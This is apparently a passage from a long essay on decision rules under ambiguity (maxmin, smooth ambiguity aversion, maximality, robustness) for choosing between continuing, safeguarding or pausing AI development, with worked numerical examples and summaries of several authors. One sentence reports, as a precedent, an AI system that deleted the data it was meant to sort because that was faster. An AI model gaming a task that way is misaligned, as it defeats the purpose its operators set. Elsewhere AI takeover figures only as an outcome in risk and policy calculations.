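The rule needs weights, which a credal set lacks. Someone who follows it could use those weights to form a precise credence but chooses not to act on it. Klibanoff and colleagues explain why with the example of a person who thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular expert is the best informed. That 20% is based on much less information than a 20% chance in a lottery, so the person may want to be more cautious about it.

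Suppose the government gives a weight of 0.9 to p = 0.1% and 0.1 to p = 3%, and φ(v) = −e^(−0.1v). Continue scores 9 in the first case and −20 in the second, which φ turns into −0.41 and −7.39. Their weighted average is −1.10. The certainty equivalent of continue, meaning the sure score that φ also turns into −1.10, is about −1.0.

| Policy | Score at 0.1% | Score at 3% | Weighted average | Certainty equivalent |
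|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 9 | −20 | 6.1 | −1.0 |
| Safeguards | 7.5 | −7 | 6.05 | 4.7 |
| Pause | −0.1 | −3 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The average value of p is 0.39%, just under the point where continue and safeguards tie, so a government that maximises expected value narrowly prefers to continue. The ambiguity-averse government clearly prefers safeguards, because the score for continue varies by 29 points between the two cases and the score for safeguards by only 14.5. The 0.1 in φ sets the strength of the aversion. A value of about 0.002 is enough to switch the choice to safeguards, and above about 0.35 the government would pause. As the value rises without limit, the rule approaches maxmin.

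Klibanoff and colleagues see a practical advantage in separating μ from φ. If two governments follow maxmin with different credal sets, an observer can't tell whether they read the evidence differently or one is more cautious. Under the smooth rule, the two governments can agree on their beliefs (μ) while disagreeing about how cautious to be (φ).

### How ambiguity aversion resembles a higher probability

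On the narrow interval, a government that follows maxmin makes the same choice as one that maximises expected value with a precise credence of 3%. With α at 0.8, it acts like one with a precise credence of 2.42%. In the smooth example, the government ranks safeguards first, pause second and continue last, as would anyone with a precise credence between 1.1% and 2%. Ambiguity aversion in these examples has the same effect as a higher probability, so an observer could not tell from a pause whether the officials who ordered it disliked ambiguity or thought catastrophe more likely.

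The resemblance depends on all three policies doing worst at the same value of p. Ellsberg's bets have different worst cases, since a bet on black is worst when the urn has no black balls and a bet on red or yellow is worst when it has no yellow ones. The resemblance would also fail if a pause could make catastrophe more likely.

The difference between maxmin and a precise credence also shows in bets on both sides of a question. Suppose an official's credal interval for a serious AI accident within ten years is 0.1% to 3%. One contract pays $100 if the accident happens, and another pays $100 if it doesn't. Under maxmin, the official values the first at 10 cents and the second at $97. No single probability gives both prices, because anyone who holds both contracts is certain to receive $100. An official with a precise credence of 3% would value them at $3 and $97, which add up to $100.

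### The maximin argument for regulating AI

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, law professor Tokson (2024) recommends a maximin strategy, which means choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. On this view, regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe, and is better than waiting until someone can measure the risk. Some commentators object that catastrophic risks nobody can quantify don't justify regulating AI. Tokson replies that governments already act on such risks when they deal with climate change and pandemics. Tokson supported SB 1047, a Californian bill to impose basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, as a small step towards this strategy, but the governor later vetoed it.

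Writers often use the names maximin and maxmin interchangeably, but only maxmin uses probabilities, which is why it would allow the heart drug discussed earlier. In the running example, catastrophe can happen under all three policies, and it scores −990 under continue, −992 under safeguards and −1,000 under pause. Maximin compares only these worst outcomes and ignores their probabilities, so it recommends continuing. Tokson's conclusion follows from maxmin on expected values, or from maximin if regulation could rule out catastrophe.

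Tokson also reports a survey in which most AI experts put the probability of human extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. A government that set p at 10% wouldn't need an ambiguity-averse rule to choose pause, because pause already has the highest expected value (−10, against −42 for safeguards and −90 for continue).

To show that such estimates are more than guesswork, Tokson suggests breaking the danger into steps and looking for precedents. AI systems already beat people at chess and Go. One system that was supposed to sort data quickly deleted the data instead because that was faster. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have been dying out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate. These precedents make the danger credible but leave a very wide range for its probability. The argument probably needs credibility most, because a rule that attends to the worst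 case must have some way to exclude far-fetched scenarios.

In an article on Knightian uncertainty, Sunstein considers when regulators should use maximin. He starts from three conditions set out by the philosopher John Rawls: the chooser can't assign probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and faces unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. Stephen Gardiner built a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic.

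AI fits Rawls's second condition badly because, as Sunstein points out, eliminating the worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. If the condition did hold, the argument for maximin would be close to trivial, since few people would object to removing a possible catastrophe if they gave up almost nothing by doing so. Rawls's conditions don't support maximin in the more interesting cases, where caution means giving up a lot.

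Economists often object that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. Sunstein rejects this objection for cases where people have no probabilities at all, because risk aversion is an attitude to known probabilities. He grants that it can succeed when uncertainty is bounded, for example if regulators know that the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%. Maximin could still require them to eliminate the danger at great cost. Maxmin works better in this case, since a government with that interval would continue in the running example.

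Another of Sunstein's examples is harder to answer. A society faces twenty hazards with an unknown chance of catastrophe, and twenty others with known chances, some as high as 90%, of serious but lesser harm. It can remove any hazard, but doing so is expensive. If it followed maximin, it might spend everything on the first group and have nothing left for the second. The same could happen to a government that applied maximin separately to AI, engineered pandemics and every other possible catastrophe.

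Sunstein advises asking how much worse the worst case is under one option than under another, and how much is lost by choosing the cautious option. Officials can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities. On the narrow interval, choosing the pause over safeguards raises the lowest score by 4 points, from −7 to −3, but lowers the score by 7.6 points if p is 0.1%. On the wide interval, it raises the lowest score by 92 points, with the same possible loss. Maxmin prefers the pause to safeguards in both cases, while Sunstein's questions make the pause look doubtful in the first and attractive in the second. He concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against possible catastrophes of unknown probability when waiting would be imprudent, though he doesn't think rationality requires them.

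Maxmin can also set the size of a safety budget. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, a set of slides responding to Jones's model of safety spending, Lashkari asks whether the government should be ambiguity averse, and writes the problem as choosing the action with the highest value under the worst probability of catastrophe in a set. If only the baseline risk is ambiguous, the worst probability is always the highest, and the earlier table of budgets gives the answer. For the wide interval, this is the budget for a 25% risk, which was 48% of GDP in Jones's full model and 25% of GDP after correcting the units. But Jones's simulations also let the share of the risk that spending can remove fall to zero. If that share is ambiguous too, the worst case is that spending achieves nothing, and the maxmin budget is zero.

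### Splitting money between causes

A funder that maximises expected value usually gives everything to the most promising project until further money would do more good elsewhere. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) shows that ambiguity aversion can be a reason to split the money. In one example, a donor has $200 and two charities to choose from. Each $100 does 1 unit of good, or 2 units if the charity's method works. The donor can't say whether the probability that the first method works is 0.25 or 0.75, and is equally unsure about the second.

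Giving all $200 to one charity has an expected value between 2.5 and 3.5. Whether splitting helps depends on how the two probabilities are related. If the methods rest on opposing theories, so that one probability is 0.25 exactly when the other is 0.75, then giving $100 to each has an expected value of 3 whichever theory is right. A donor who follows maxmin will split the money, since this raises the lowest expected value from 2.5 to 3. If both probabilities could be 0.25 at once, the lowest expected value of splitting is also 2.5, so the donor has no reason to prefer it.

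Buchak's examples include medical research programmes that assume different causes of a disease. Research on controlling AI may contain similar pairs, such as one programme that will work only if a system's goals are visible in its internal workings and another designed for systems whose goals are not visible there. The argument does not support spreading money over projects that would all fail for the same reason. It also depends on what others fund. If most donors already support the first programme, an ambiguity-averse donor may do best to give everything to the second. A government that determines the whole field's funding has more reason to divide its money.

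Buchak concludes that ambiguity aversion weakens the case for spending on existential risk. She compares a programme certain to do 1 unit of good with one that lowers the probability of a catastrophe worth −100. If the reduction might be anything from 0 to 2 percentage points, the second programme's expected value ranges from 0 to 2. The middle of that range equals the sure programme's value, so ambiguity-averse donors prefer the sure programme. Risk aversion favours the catastrophe programme, because it makes the worst outcome less likely. For donors averse to both risk and ambiguity, the choice depends on which aversion is stronger.

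A model posted on an online forum separates two sources of ambiguity. In the first case, safety work would certainly prevent a catastrophe, but nobody knows whether one is coming. Safety work leads to a world worth 100 either way, while an ordinary charitable project leads to 101 if there was no danger and 1 if there was. An ambiguity-averse person chooses the safety work. In the second case, the catastrophe is certain to come unless safety work prevents it, and nobody knows whether it will. Safety work leads to 100 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, while the ordinary project leads to 1 for certain, so a strongly ambiguity-averse person chooses the ordinary project. Real safety work involves both kinds of ambiguity, but the running example contains only the first.

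### What happened when economists added ambiguity aversion to climate models

Climate economists have tested these rules in far more detail than anyone has for AI. *Ambiguity and Climate Policy* (Millner, Dietz and Heal, 2010) proved that greater ambiguity aversion can lead to larger or smaller emissions cuts, depending on the model. When Millner, Dietz and Heal added smooth ambiguity aversion to a well-known climate-economy model, the value of cutting emissions rose with the strength of the aversion, and in some plausible cases the increase was very large.

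In *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni studied the collapse of the Atlantic current that carries heat northwards. They used interviews in which climate scientists gave the probability of a collapse at different levels of warming. At 4°C of warming, three scientists put it at 40% or more, while three others saw no risk at any level. Berger and colleagues gave every scientist equal weight, assumed that a collapse would cost 20% of GDP, and solved the model for different strengths of aversion to risk and to ambiguity. For each version, the table shows how far emissions between 2010 and 2100 fall below those in the standard model without a catastrophe, and the implied carbon price for 2015.

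| Risk aversion | Ambiguity aversion | Extra cut in emissions | Carbon price per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15% | $20.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 19% | $21.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 32% | $24.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 42% | $27.0 |

The first row is ordinary expected utility, because risk aversion and ambiguity aversion are equally strong there. Most of the change in policy in that row comes from allowing for a collapse at all. Raising ambiguity aversion to 10 adds four percentage points to the cut, while raising risk aversion to 10 adds seventeen. Ambiguity aversion has a larger effect when a collapse would cost more. In a version with risk aversion at 4, raising ambiguity aversion from none to 10 lowered emissions by a further 1.3% if a collapse would cost 10% of GDP, and by 19.8% if it would cost 30%.

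Berger and colleagues also calculate a "distorted probability", the probability of collapse at which an ordinary expected-utility maximiser would value the future as the ambiguity-averse planner does. In the second row of the table, the scientists' average probability is 6.2% and the distorted probability is 7.2%. As in the running example, ambiguity aversion has an effect similar to raising the probability, though the increase here is modest.

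The direction of the effect depended mainly on whether cutting emissions brought the scientists' estimates closer together. It did, because they disagreed much more about a very warm world than about a slightly warmer one, so cutting emissions reduced both ambiguity and danger. In the running example, safeguards and a pause likewise reduce both. On the narrow interval, the probability of catastrophe spans 2.9 percentage points under continue, 1.45 under safeguards and 0.29 under pause.

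Other kinds of ambiguity can weaken a policy. TranSpread's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025), a press release on a model by Peixin Liu and co-authors, reports an optimal emissions cut of 51.5% without ambiguity. Aversion to ambiguity about how strongly the climate responds to emissions raised it to 56.9%, and aversion to ambiguity about economic damage raised it to 54.1%. Aversion to ambiguity about the cost of cutting emissions lowered it to 48.8%. For AI, ambiguity about the cost of safeguards would likewise weaken the case for them. Ambiguity about the benefits of AI would weaken the case for continuing rather than pausing, because only the payoff from continuing depends on the size of those benefits.

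### Does the most extreme estimate decide?

Suppose 99 experts say that p is 0.1% and one says 25%. The average is about 0.35%, so continuing has the highest expected value. A government that includes all 100 estimates in its credal set and follows maxmin will pause. It would still pause if the 99 lowered their estimates to zero, but it would continue if the one expert's estimate were removed. People who want a pause would have an incentive to find the most alarming expert, and their opponents would have an incentive to get that expert excluded.

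The same complaint applies to the α-maxmin rule, which also depends only on the ends of the interval. The smooth rule uses weights, so it can avoid this problem, but whether it does depends on φ. With the function used above, a weight of about 1 in 220,000 on 25%, with the rest on 0.1%, is enough to make pause the best policy. Under expected value, the required weight is 7.6%. If the aversion is ten times weaker, with 0.01 in place of 0.1 in φ, the required weight is about 3.6%. A government could hardly choose between these versions of φ from the formula alone and would need to see what each implies.

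Defenders of maxmin can reply that one expert's 25% belongs in the credal set only if the evidence doesn't rule it out. Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic limits what goes into the set, and Berger and colleagues require every model in theirs to be consistent with the available information. If the 25% is consistent with the evidence, ignoring it because 99 people disagree is a mistake, especially when those people have all read the same few papers. Expected value can also be sensitive to a few high estimates, as the averages in the previous section showed.

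This reply removes the worst cases, such as a credal set that includes a crank's estimate, but the policy still depends heavily on a yes-or-no decision about which estimates to admit. Officials who half-believe a high estimate can give it half the weight under expected value, but under maxmin they must either include or exclude it. If all the other estimates are below 0.4%, including a single estimate of 3% changes the government's choice from continuing to pausing. Officials who found it hard to choose a weight may find this decision no easier.

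### Whether governments should share the attitude

Ambiguity aversion might also be a bias, in which case governments should correct for it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain the Ellsberg choices as a habit of guarding against tricksters. They argue that treating such choices as rational leads to behaviour most economists would call absurd, such as considering sunk costs or turning down free information.

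An experiment that Ghirardato and colleagues describe gives some support to the charge of bias. Craig Fox and Amos Tversky asked pedestrians in Berkeley, California, how much they would pay for bets on the temperature in San Francisco and in Istanbul. The bets came in complementary pairs. One bet in each pair was certain to pay $100, so someone who bought both would have no reason to care which city it was. On average people offered about $41 for the San Francisco pair and $25 for the Istanbul pair. Other experiments have found that people sometimes seek ambiguity, particularly on subjects where they feel competent. If the attitude depends on confidence, AI enthusiasts in a ministry might welcome ambiguity about AI, which would be a poor basis for policy.

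Policymakers seem to share the public's dislike of ambiguity. Loïc Berger and Valentina Bosetti ran an experiment with delegates to the 2015 climate conference in Paris and found that most were ambiguity averse. They also tested whether the delegates were just bad at combining probabilities, for example by treating a lottery over lotteries differently from the equivalent single lottery. This didn't fully explain the results, which suggests that the delegates had a real preference about unknown probabilities. Even a real preference could be a bad guide to public decisions.

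The stronger defence is that violating Savage's axioms may not be an error. Berger and colleagues argue that doing so is not irrational when information is too poor to support a single probability. Klibanoff and colleagues are more guarded. They say it is debatable whether the Ellsberg choices should be a standard of rationality, but beyond debate that many people would find their choices justified after reflection. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's trickster explanation accounts less well for such people, who know that nobody has rigged the urn and still prefer the bet with known odds. The charge that ambiguity aversion leads to absurd behaviour elsewhere doesn't depend on tricksters and needs a separate answer.

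Even if ambiguity aversion is permissible for individuals, it may not be for a government, which acts for others. Buchak distinguishes three standards for such choices: the chooser's own attitude, the attitudes of the people the choice is meant to help, and an attitude that is objectively right for everyone. The second seems the most natural for a democracy, but citizens differ in how much they dislike ambiguity, so the government would have to combine their attitudes, much as it would have to pool the experts' probabilities.

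## Wide credal intervals that leave several policies permissible

The rules in the previous section always rank continue, safeguards and pause, but officials have to settle on a degree of caution first. Some philosophers think the policies may have no ranking if their order depends on which probability officials use and officials have no reason to favour one. In that case, no policy would be better than the others, but they wouldn't be equally good either. Officials can still rule out policies that do badly throughout the credal set, but they have to choose among the rest on some other basis.

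### Maximality and E-admissibility

Maximality rules out an option only if one rival has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. E-admissibility permits an option only if it is best or tied for best under at least one probability in the set.

Both rules permit all three policies on both the narrow and the wide interval, since each policy is best somewhere between 0.1% and 3%. On an interval from 0.5% to 1.5%, both rules permit only safeguards, which score 5.5 at the bottom and 0.5 at the top, compared with 5 and −5 for continuing and −0.5 and −1.5 for pausing. An imprecise credence can therefore settle the choice as definitely as a precise one. More than one policy is permissible only when one of the switching points, 0.4% or 2%, falls inside the officials' interval.

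Under maximality or E-admissibility, adding probabilities to the credal set can make more options permissible but never fewer. Suppose again that 99 experts say 0.1% and one says 25%, and that the set includes every probability in between. Under either rule, the one high estimate makes safeguards and a pause permissible, but the government may still continue. Under maxmin, the same estimate means the government must pause.

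### A policy that is never best

The two rules differ on some compromises. Suppose that safeguards reduce the benefit by 7 units instead of 2, so that they score 3 − 500p, and that the 2-unit version is not available.

| Policy | Score | At 0.1% | At 1% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10 − 1000p | 9 | 0 | −20 |
| Dearer safeguards | 3 − 500p | 2.5 | −2 | −12 |
| Pause | −100p | −0.1 | −1 | −3 |
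| Lottery (40% continue, 60% pause) | 4 − 460p | 3.5 | −0.6 | −9.8 |

More expensive safeguards beat continuing only when p is above 1.4%, and they beat a pause only when p is below 0.75%. No value of p meets both conditions, so the safeguards are never the best policy and E-admissibility rules them out. Maximality permits them on the narrow interval because neither alternative beats them at every value of p in it. Continuing is worse than the safeguards when p is 3%, and pausing is worse than them when p is 0.1%.

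In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) compares the faults of the two rules and leans towards maximality. Maximality can permit a policy that isn't best under any probability function in the set, which is odd. E-admissibility is also odd, because it permits more expensive safeguards if the only alternative is continuing, and also if the only alternative is a pause, yet forbids them when both alternatives are available, so officials who follow it can't reach a verdict by comparing policies two at a time. Mogensen adds that no probability function strictly favours both of the common choices in Ellsberg's experiment, bets I and IV, which counts against E-admissibility if those choices are rational. This is a weaker point, because each bet is best under some probability functions in the set, so E-admissibility permits each choice on its own.

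The last row of the table gives a reason to reject dearer safeguards after all. *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (Thornley 2026) uses the fact that, under standard assumptions, if an option is never best, some lottery over the other options beats it. Here, a lottery with a 40% chance of continuing and a 60% chance of pausing scores 1 + 40p more than dearer safeguards, so it is better whatever p is. If the government is willing to draw lots, maximality rules out dearer safeguards too.

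Clifton objects that officials lose this preference once the lottery is drawn. They must then either continue or pause, and they don't prefer either to more expensive safeguards. Thornley grants that this seems implausible but replies that it can make sense to prefer a lottery to each of its outcomes. For example, someone who can help either Amy or Bobby might toss a coin because that is fairer than just choosing Bobby. Fairness explains that case well, but it gives a government no reason to choose its AI policy by lottery.

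### Suspending judgment about a pause

Suspending judgment between two options differs from being indifferent between them. An indifferent person thinks the options are equally good, so any small improvement to one should lead them to choose it. An official with a precise credence of about 1.1% is indifferent between continuing and pausing, and would choose the pause if it came with a bonus of one point. The same bonus would not decide the matter for an official with the narrow interval, because continuing would still be ahead by 8.1 points at 0.1%, while the pause would be ahead by 18 at 3%. The bonus would have to exceed 9.1 points for the pause to be better at every credence in the interval.

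DiGiovanni's main example of suspended judgment is about whether pausing AI would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe or raise it, since a pause could backfire. After much thought, a person finds that neither side has the stronger case, but doesn't think the two cases are equally strong either. DiGiovanni represents this state as a credence of 0.45 to 0.65 that a pause would lower the risk. He offers the example as an illustration and is not confident that beliefs about a pause should really be so imprecise. (The running example assumes that a pause lowers the risk, so this doubt doesn't arise there.)

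The person in the example gives some weight to the nearly 34,000 people who signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause. The letter later reaches 40,000 signatures. Someone whose credence was exactly 0.5 should now think that a pause would probably help. DiGiovanni argues that someone who had no idea whether a pause was more likely to help or harm should still have no idea, because the new evidence is so slight.

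Suppose, for illustration, that the extra signatures are 1.05 times as likely if a pause would lower the risk as if it would raise it. Every member of the credal set then multiplies its odds by 1.05, and the interval moves from 0.45–0.65 to about 0.46–0.66, which still contains 0.5. But five independent pieces of evidence this strong would lift the whole original interval above 0.5. Bringing it all below 0.5 would take thirteen equally strong pieces of evidence against a pause, because the top of the interval is further from 0.5 than the bottom is.

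A government with imprecise credences could therefore keep the same view of which policies are permissible despite new petitions, polls and minor research results. One with a precise credence close to 2% might switch between safeguards and a pause with every piece of news. These switches would matter little unless switching is itself expensive, because the two policies have nearly the same expected value at that point.

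### Whether an interval is less arbitrary than a number

DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness* that the problem with naming one probability is arbitrariness. Someone can easily say 0.55 but may have no reason to choose it over 0.5 or 0.6. DiGiovanni is replying to the common suspicion that people who refuse to name one probability just find it uncomfortable.

The ends of an interval look arbitrary too. DiGiovanni asks why the credence in his example should be 0.45 to 0.65 and not 0.42 to 0.66, or 0.5 to 0.7. He answers that our standards for weighing evidence are vague, like the word "heap". No exact number of grains makes a heap, but some piles clearly are heaps and others clearly aren't. An interval with somewhat arbitrary ends still describes the person's state of mind better than a single number, which adds a judgement the person has never made.

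In the running example, vague endpoints often don't affect which policies the rules permit. The bottom of the narrow interval could be anywhere below 0.4%, and the top anywhere above 2%, with the same result. But an official who put the top at 1.5% and was unsure whether the bottom was 0.3% or 0.5% wouldn't know whether continuing was permissible. Precise credences have the same weakness near a switching point.

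Officials could average over the interval to get a single probability, but the result depends on how they describe the problem. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and officials put the probability of each, given the earlier ones, between 10% and 40%. Multiplying the lowest figures gives 0.1% and multiplying the highest gives 6.4%. The midpoint of that range is 3.25%, which favours a pause. If officials instead take the midpoint for each step, 25%, and multiply, they get about 1.6%, which favours safeguards. Even if they always average step by step, another analyst might divide the same danger into different steps and get a third answer.

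Another suggestion is that officials should use the number they would give if forced to name one. DiGiovanni treats this forced guess as one more piece of evidence. It might be a good guide in a field where a person's guesses have usually been right, but in an unfamiliar field the person may not know whether the guess reflects the facts or a bias. Even if it is the best single number the person can give, it may not accurately describe what they believe.

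### Choosing among permissible policies

When maximality leaves several options open, DiGiovanni recommends suspending judgment about which has the best total consequences and choosing on other grounds. He mentions rules against dishonesty, virtues such as compassion, and a duty to end serious wrongs happening now. A government might consider the legal limits on its powers, its promises to voters, or whether the burden of a pause would fall mostly on people who had little say in it.

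When several policies are permissible, a surprisingly small consideration can decide between them. On the narrow interval, making the pause one point better doesn't settle the choice between pausing and continuing, but a minor election promise could. DiGiovanni can explain the difference, because the promise isn't an estimate of total consequences and so doesn't have to outweigh the uncertainty about them. Even so, a government that continued because of the promise might do 17 points worse than if it had paused. If all three policies are permissible, ministers could also exploit the freedom by choosing the one their party always wanted, and critics would have no published probability to dispute.

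### Mogensen's two charities

Philosophically, much of this debate comes from Mogensen's comparison of two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets and, by one estimate, saves a young child's life for about $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to grant a wish to a critically ill child. Many people who try to do the most good with their money think the first charity is obviously better.

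Mogensen asks what happens if donors count every consequence, including those in the distant future. Saving children may increase the population, or reduce it if parents respond by having fewer children, and studies disagree about the overall effect. A larger population might strain the environment or speed up innovation, and either could slightly change the risk of human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that lowering that risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, because so many people could live in the future. The lives the nets save directly are therefore a tiny part of the calculation.

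If the evidence about these distant effects is as poor as it seems, a reasonable credal set will contain some probability function that ranks Make-A-Wish higher. Maximality then permits donating to either charity. Mogensen does not recommend Make-A-Wish, and admits that nobody can prove credences must be spread so widely. The argument relies on a strong and widely shared intuition about how little anyone knows. Mogensen extends it to projects that aim to prevent extinction, including work on AI, because they lack good evidence of success.

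DiGiovanni concludes more generally that impartial concern for everyone who will ever live gives no reason to prefer any action to another. He argues that to have such a reason, a person would need grounds to expect that an idealised, perfectly informed version of themselves would give one action a higher expected value. In his view, our understanding of the consequences is too coarse to provide those grounds, partly because nobody has thought of all the possibilities.

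### The objection that maximality permits too much

Some philosophers take these conclusions as proof that an assumption is wrong. DiGiovanni lists Richard Chappell and Mogensen himself among the critics who think that some actions are obviously better for the world than others. He replies that nobody can simply see which action has better consequences across all of history, and that adjusting our beliefs until they gave the verdict we wanted would be motivated reasoning. He adds that maximality is not permissive about everyday aims, since no sensible probability function implies that walking blindly down the middle of a road is safer than using the pavement.

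A more technical complaint is that a single probability function can turn a clear verdict into none. Aldred (2026), in *Results*, describes a prize-winning essay by Magnus Vinding that proposes degrees of preference instead. One of its formulas takes the range of expected values for each of two options and divides the difference between the ranges' midpoints by the sum of their half-widths. By this measure, safeguards beat continuing by 0.26 and pausing by 0.21 on the narrow interval. On the wide interval, pausing beats safeguards by 0.56 and continuing by 0.75.

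These figures are more informative than saying that everything is permissible. But a midpoint gives equal weight to both ends of the interval, and a person with an imprecise credence may see no reason to do that. One of the competition's judges also doubted that the boundaries of a credal set are clear enough for such calculations.

Maximality can also permit a series of choices that together forgo a sure gain. Mogensen discusses a version of this problem from Elga. Suppose an official assigns some claim an imprecise probability of 0.3 to 0.7. One bet pays $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and a second bet does the reverse. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5. Each bet on its own has an expected value between −$2.50 and $7.50, so maximality permits the official to refuse the first and then the second, forgoing the $5.

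The official can avoid this by judging whole plans. Accepting both bets is better than refusing both under every probability, so maximality rules out the plan of refusing both. Judging whole plans means giving up the principle that a choice should depend only on the options still open, which DiGiovanni thinks is much less plausible than his own premises. In a government, though, different departments make the choices. One might refuse to fund a measure that is useful only if AI is dangerous, while another refuses to fund one that is useful only if AI is safe. Each refusal could be permissible on its own even though refusing both is a mistake, and somebody would have to look at both decisions to notice.

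### The case for acting on a best guess

In *Reasons to Act on Your Best Guess*, an essay for the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), Michael Dickens argues that people who want to do the most good should act as though they had precise probabilities and expected values, even if they never write them down.

Part of the argument is that this kind of ignorance affects every decision. Nobody can list all the ways a sandwich might be deadly, yet people eat sandwiches. Dickens also points out that good reasons can be hard to put into words, as when mathematicians sense that a conjecture is true long before they can prove it. There is also no obvious point at which forecasting stops working. Dice are easy to predict, wars and elections are harder, and the far future is harder still. DiGiovanni doubts that success at forecasting politics is much evidence that we can forecast the far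 future. Dickens answers that one could equally doubt whether success up to 2025 is any evidence that we can forecast 2027.

DiGiovanni replied in September 2026 that the difference is one of degree. In his view, an action is incomparable with its rivals only when the imprecision is large enough that the comparison depends on arbitrary choices, and in the sandwich case it isn't that large. He also doesn't require a formal justification. A person may rely on reasons that are hard to articulate, but needs to show that they favour one option on balance.

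This answers the sandwich example, because every reasonable probability function agrees that eating the sandwich is safe, just as every value from 0.5% to 1.5% favours safeguards. The argument about forecasting is stronger. A good record is a reason to narrow an interval, and there is no sharp line beyond which past success stops counting. But Dickens, who sets imprecise probabilities aside, doesn't show that forecasters' success requires reducing the interval to a single value rather than just narrowing it.

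Dickens also claims that considerations on both sides can balance in expectation. In Dickens's example, Alice has two hidden piles of objects. She is right-handed, which might make the right pile bigger, but English speakers read from left to right, which might favour the left. Dickens expects the piles to balance on average. When Alice shows a pebble from the left pile, Dickens concludes that this pile is now probably heavier, because an object drawn at random is more likely to come from the heavier pile.

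A commenter objected that the pebble is much better evidence than the vague considerations before it, so it would count whether or not those considerations balanced. A fairer test would be a breeze that blows a little dust from one pile to the other. Someone who thought the earlier considerations balanced exactly should base their judgment on the dust, while someone who had suspended judgment need not. Dickens cannot imagine finding the two cases in DiGiovanni's pause example neither equally nor unequally plausible. He concedes that every argument he knows about this comes down to intuition.

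### Near-term aims and the far future

Mogensen's and DiGiovanni's broadest conclusions depend on counting the whole future, which most governments don't do. At the 7% discount rate in Shulman and Thornley's cautious calculation, a benefit a century from now counts for less than 1/800 of the same benefit today, so the distant future can't dominate the result. Maximality favours the AI safety spending Shulman and Thornley propose over doing nothing, provided that it would lower the risk by enough to pay for itself under every probability function in the set.

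If officials did count the whole future, they might not even be able to conclude that a successful safety project is good. In one of DiGiovanni's illustrative calculations, research on controlling AI lowers the chance of an AI takeover by 2 percentage points. One of those points goes to a future run by benevolent people, and the other goes to futures worth little or nothing. He values the takeover future at 0.7, since AI systems might still create much that is valuable. The project's net value is +0.0058 if the benevolent human future is worth 2, and −0.0122 if it is worth 0.2. A government whose first duty is to its living citizens would treat a takeover as a catastrophe, as the running example does, and would not have to make this comparison.

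The complaint that a single number is arbitrary does apply to such a government. Its value of p concerns a danger that people alive today could face, and it may have no good reason to prefer any one figure between 0.1% and 25% to the others. If so, it can still have three permissible policies even though it ignores everything after this century. Insensitivity to small new evidence applies for the same reason. Dickens's appeal to forecasting is also more persuasive here than for the far future, because events will soon settle some forecasts about AI, and officials can see whose were accurate.

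## Choosing policies that hold up across the whole range of estimates

Officials who find several policies permissible still have to adopt one. Some writers suggest that they look for measures that do acceptably whichever estimate of p is right, instead of trying to settle which one is. This appeals to people who think the estimates are guesswork and to planners who already prepare for floods and wars without knowing the odds.

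### Why restrictions need a public justification

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) start from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stops companies from releasing AI models therefore owes an explanation to everyone who is worse off as a result. If that explanation depends on a forecaster's probability, the forecaster needs reasons that could persuade a sceptic.

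Car insurers can estimate risk from past accidents, but nothing like human extinction through AI has ever happened. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard the resulting numbers as guesses. They add that it is impossible to tell from a forecaster's record whether that person overestimates rare disasters.

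In "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development and should instead adopt policies that fit a range of risk estimates and "are on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". They object to governments using forecasts of extinction to justify public policy, but not to researchers or companies using them.

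In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the same two writers call this principle robustness, which means preferring policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. Their examples include research on AI risks, early warning systems, incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers. They reject nonproliferation, or attempts to limit how many organisations have powerful AI, for instance through licences or a ban on models that anyone can download. Such limits might help contain a superintelligence, but they would fail if a model leaked, and they would concentrate the market, so that a flaw in one model could affect everything built on it.

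They would cautiously encourage the release of downloadable models, which fits badly with robustness because they admit that this might make a superintelligent system harder to control. If the possibility of harm counts against licensing, it should count against these releases too. They also want governments to be ready to change course, but a government can't recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

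In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a restriction needs a stronger justification if it responds to harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens people who wouldn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They accept that limiting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run. But they expect rivals to catch up within months, so they would rather spend money protecting hospitals, power grids and other likely targets.

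### Whether uncertainty counts against both sides

Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. One reader of the 2024 essay replied that uncertainty weakens this claim too, because it is hard to see how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader agreed that policies should be helpful if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also be helpful if it is high.

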